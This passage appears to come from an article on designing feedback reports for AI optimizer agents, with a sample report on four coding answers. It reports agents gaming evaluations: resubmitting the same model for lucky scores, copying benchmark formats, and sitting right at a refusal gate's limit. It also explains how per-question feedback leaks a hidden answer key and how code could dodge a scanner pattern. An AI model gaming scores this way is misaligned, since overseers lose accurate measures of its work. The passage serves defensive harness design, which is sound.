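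Optimizers can still find shortcuts to a high score when it combines several behaviours. In a week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model GLM-4-32B, twelve agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. A gate rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the gate rejected it, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had failed on refusals. The best accepted method was right at the gate's limit, as expected when a score rewards everything the gate permits.

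### What to show and what to hide

These experiments suggest including four things in a report for a language model:

- *Separate metrics*, each with its direction and current level. An agent that works on a geometric mean needs to know which benchmark is holding it down.
- *Limits*, with the measured value beside each one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent months discovering constraints that a valid solution had to meet.
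- *Reasons for failures*, with the transcript or the line of code, so that the optimizer can check a judge's explanation before acting on it.
- *Uncertainty*, including the number of runs and the size of a difference that chance could explain.

Uncertainty in scores makes them less accurate and also gives agents a way to cheat. Chen and colleagues classed 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one such attempt reached the top three of its leaderboard. A harness can remove the incentive by averaging repeated results for the same method instead of keeping the highest.

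Other kinds of detail make cheating easier. In ten of the 39 cases, training data copied a benchmark's format, which an agent can do only if it knows which benchmark to copy. None of the ten reached the top three, so naming the benchmarks seems to have been worth the risk, at least with a second model checking the code.

Results for individual hidden questions are more dangerous. Suppose a hidden test has ten yes-or-no questions. If an optimizer answers "yes" to all of them and the report shows which are wrong, one attempt reveals every correct answer. If the report shows only the total, the optimizer can change one answer at a time and work out the whole key in ten attempts. Reporting only the total therefore slows the leak but does not stop it, so the harness also has to limit the number of attempts.

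An optimizer can also affect the score through the answer format that a grader expects. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for prompts that lowered scores instead of raising them. It found one that added irrelevant trivia to the instructions, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most responses, the model copied a placeholder from the instructions where its answer should have been. An optimizer could presumably also use format to raise scores without improving the model's reasoning.

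A useful test for each detail is whether it would help someone fix the program honestly. The line with the unchecked input passes, but the text pattern the scanner uses to find such lines does not, because an optimizer could rewrite the line to avoid the pattern without fixing the vulnerability. The same goes for the judge's prompt and the expected outputs of hidden tests. The optimizer should receive full transcripts from the feedback tasks, only scores from the selection tasks, and no final held-out metrics until the search is over.

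### A report on answers A to D

The following report is for a language model that revises the coding assistant's prompt. The causes of the failed tests are invented, and the other results come from the earlier examples.

> *Goal:* Write correct code that looks up customer records, and explain it so that someone who did not write it can run it.
>
> *Limit:* At most 5% of answers may have a security flaw. Better results on other metrics do not make up for exceeding this limit.
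>
> *Priorities within the limit:* Pass more tests first, then improve the explanation.

| Answer | Tests passed | Security flaws | Explanation | Reasons for lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.9 | The customer's name goes unchecked into the database query. The explanation leaves one technical term undefined. |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.5 | The program crashes if the search field is empty. The explanation omits the case of a missing customer and gives the steps out of order. |
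| C | 5 of 10 | 0 | 1.0 | The program returns only the first customer when several match. |
| D | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.2 | The explanation has no example call, omits the case of a missing customer and leaves technical terms undefined. |

> *Uncertainty:* One flaw in four answers is compatible with a true flaw rate anywhere between about 1% and 81%. Three gradings of A's explanation ranged from 0.8 to 1.0, so the difference between A and C may be due to chance.
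>
> *Next check:* The harness will run any revised prompt on new requests and will also apply tests not listed here.

The model could use this report to add instructions to keep user input separate from the database query, handle empty searches and multiple matches, and include an example call. The weighted sum ranks D first but doesn't show that D's explanation lacks an example.

The model might still ignore the limit, because stating it in a report does not enforce it. The harness should run the old and new prompts on the same new requests and reject the revision if its flaw rate exceeds the limit, whatever its other scores. Four answers are far too few to decide this, since showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 answers without the flaw.
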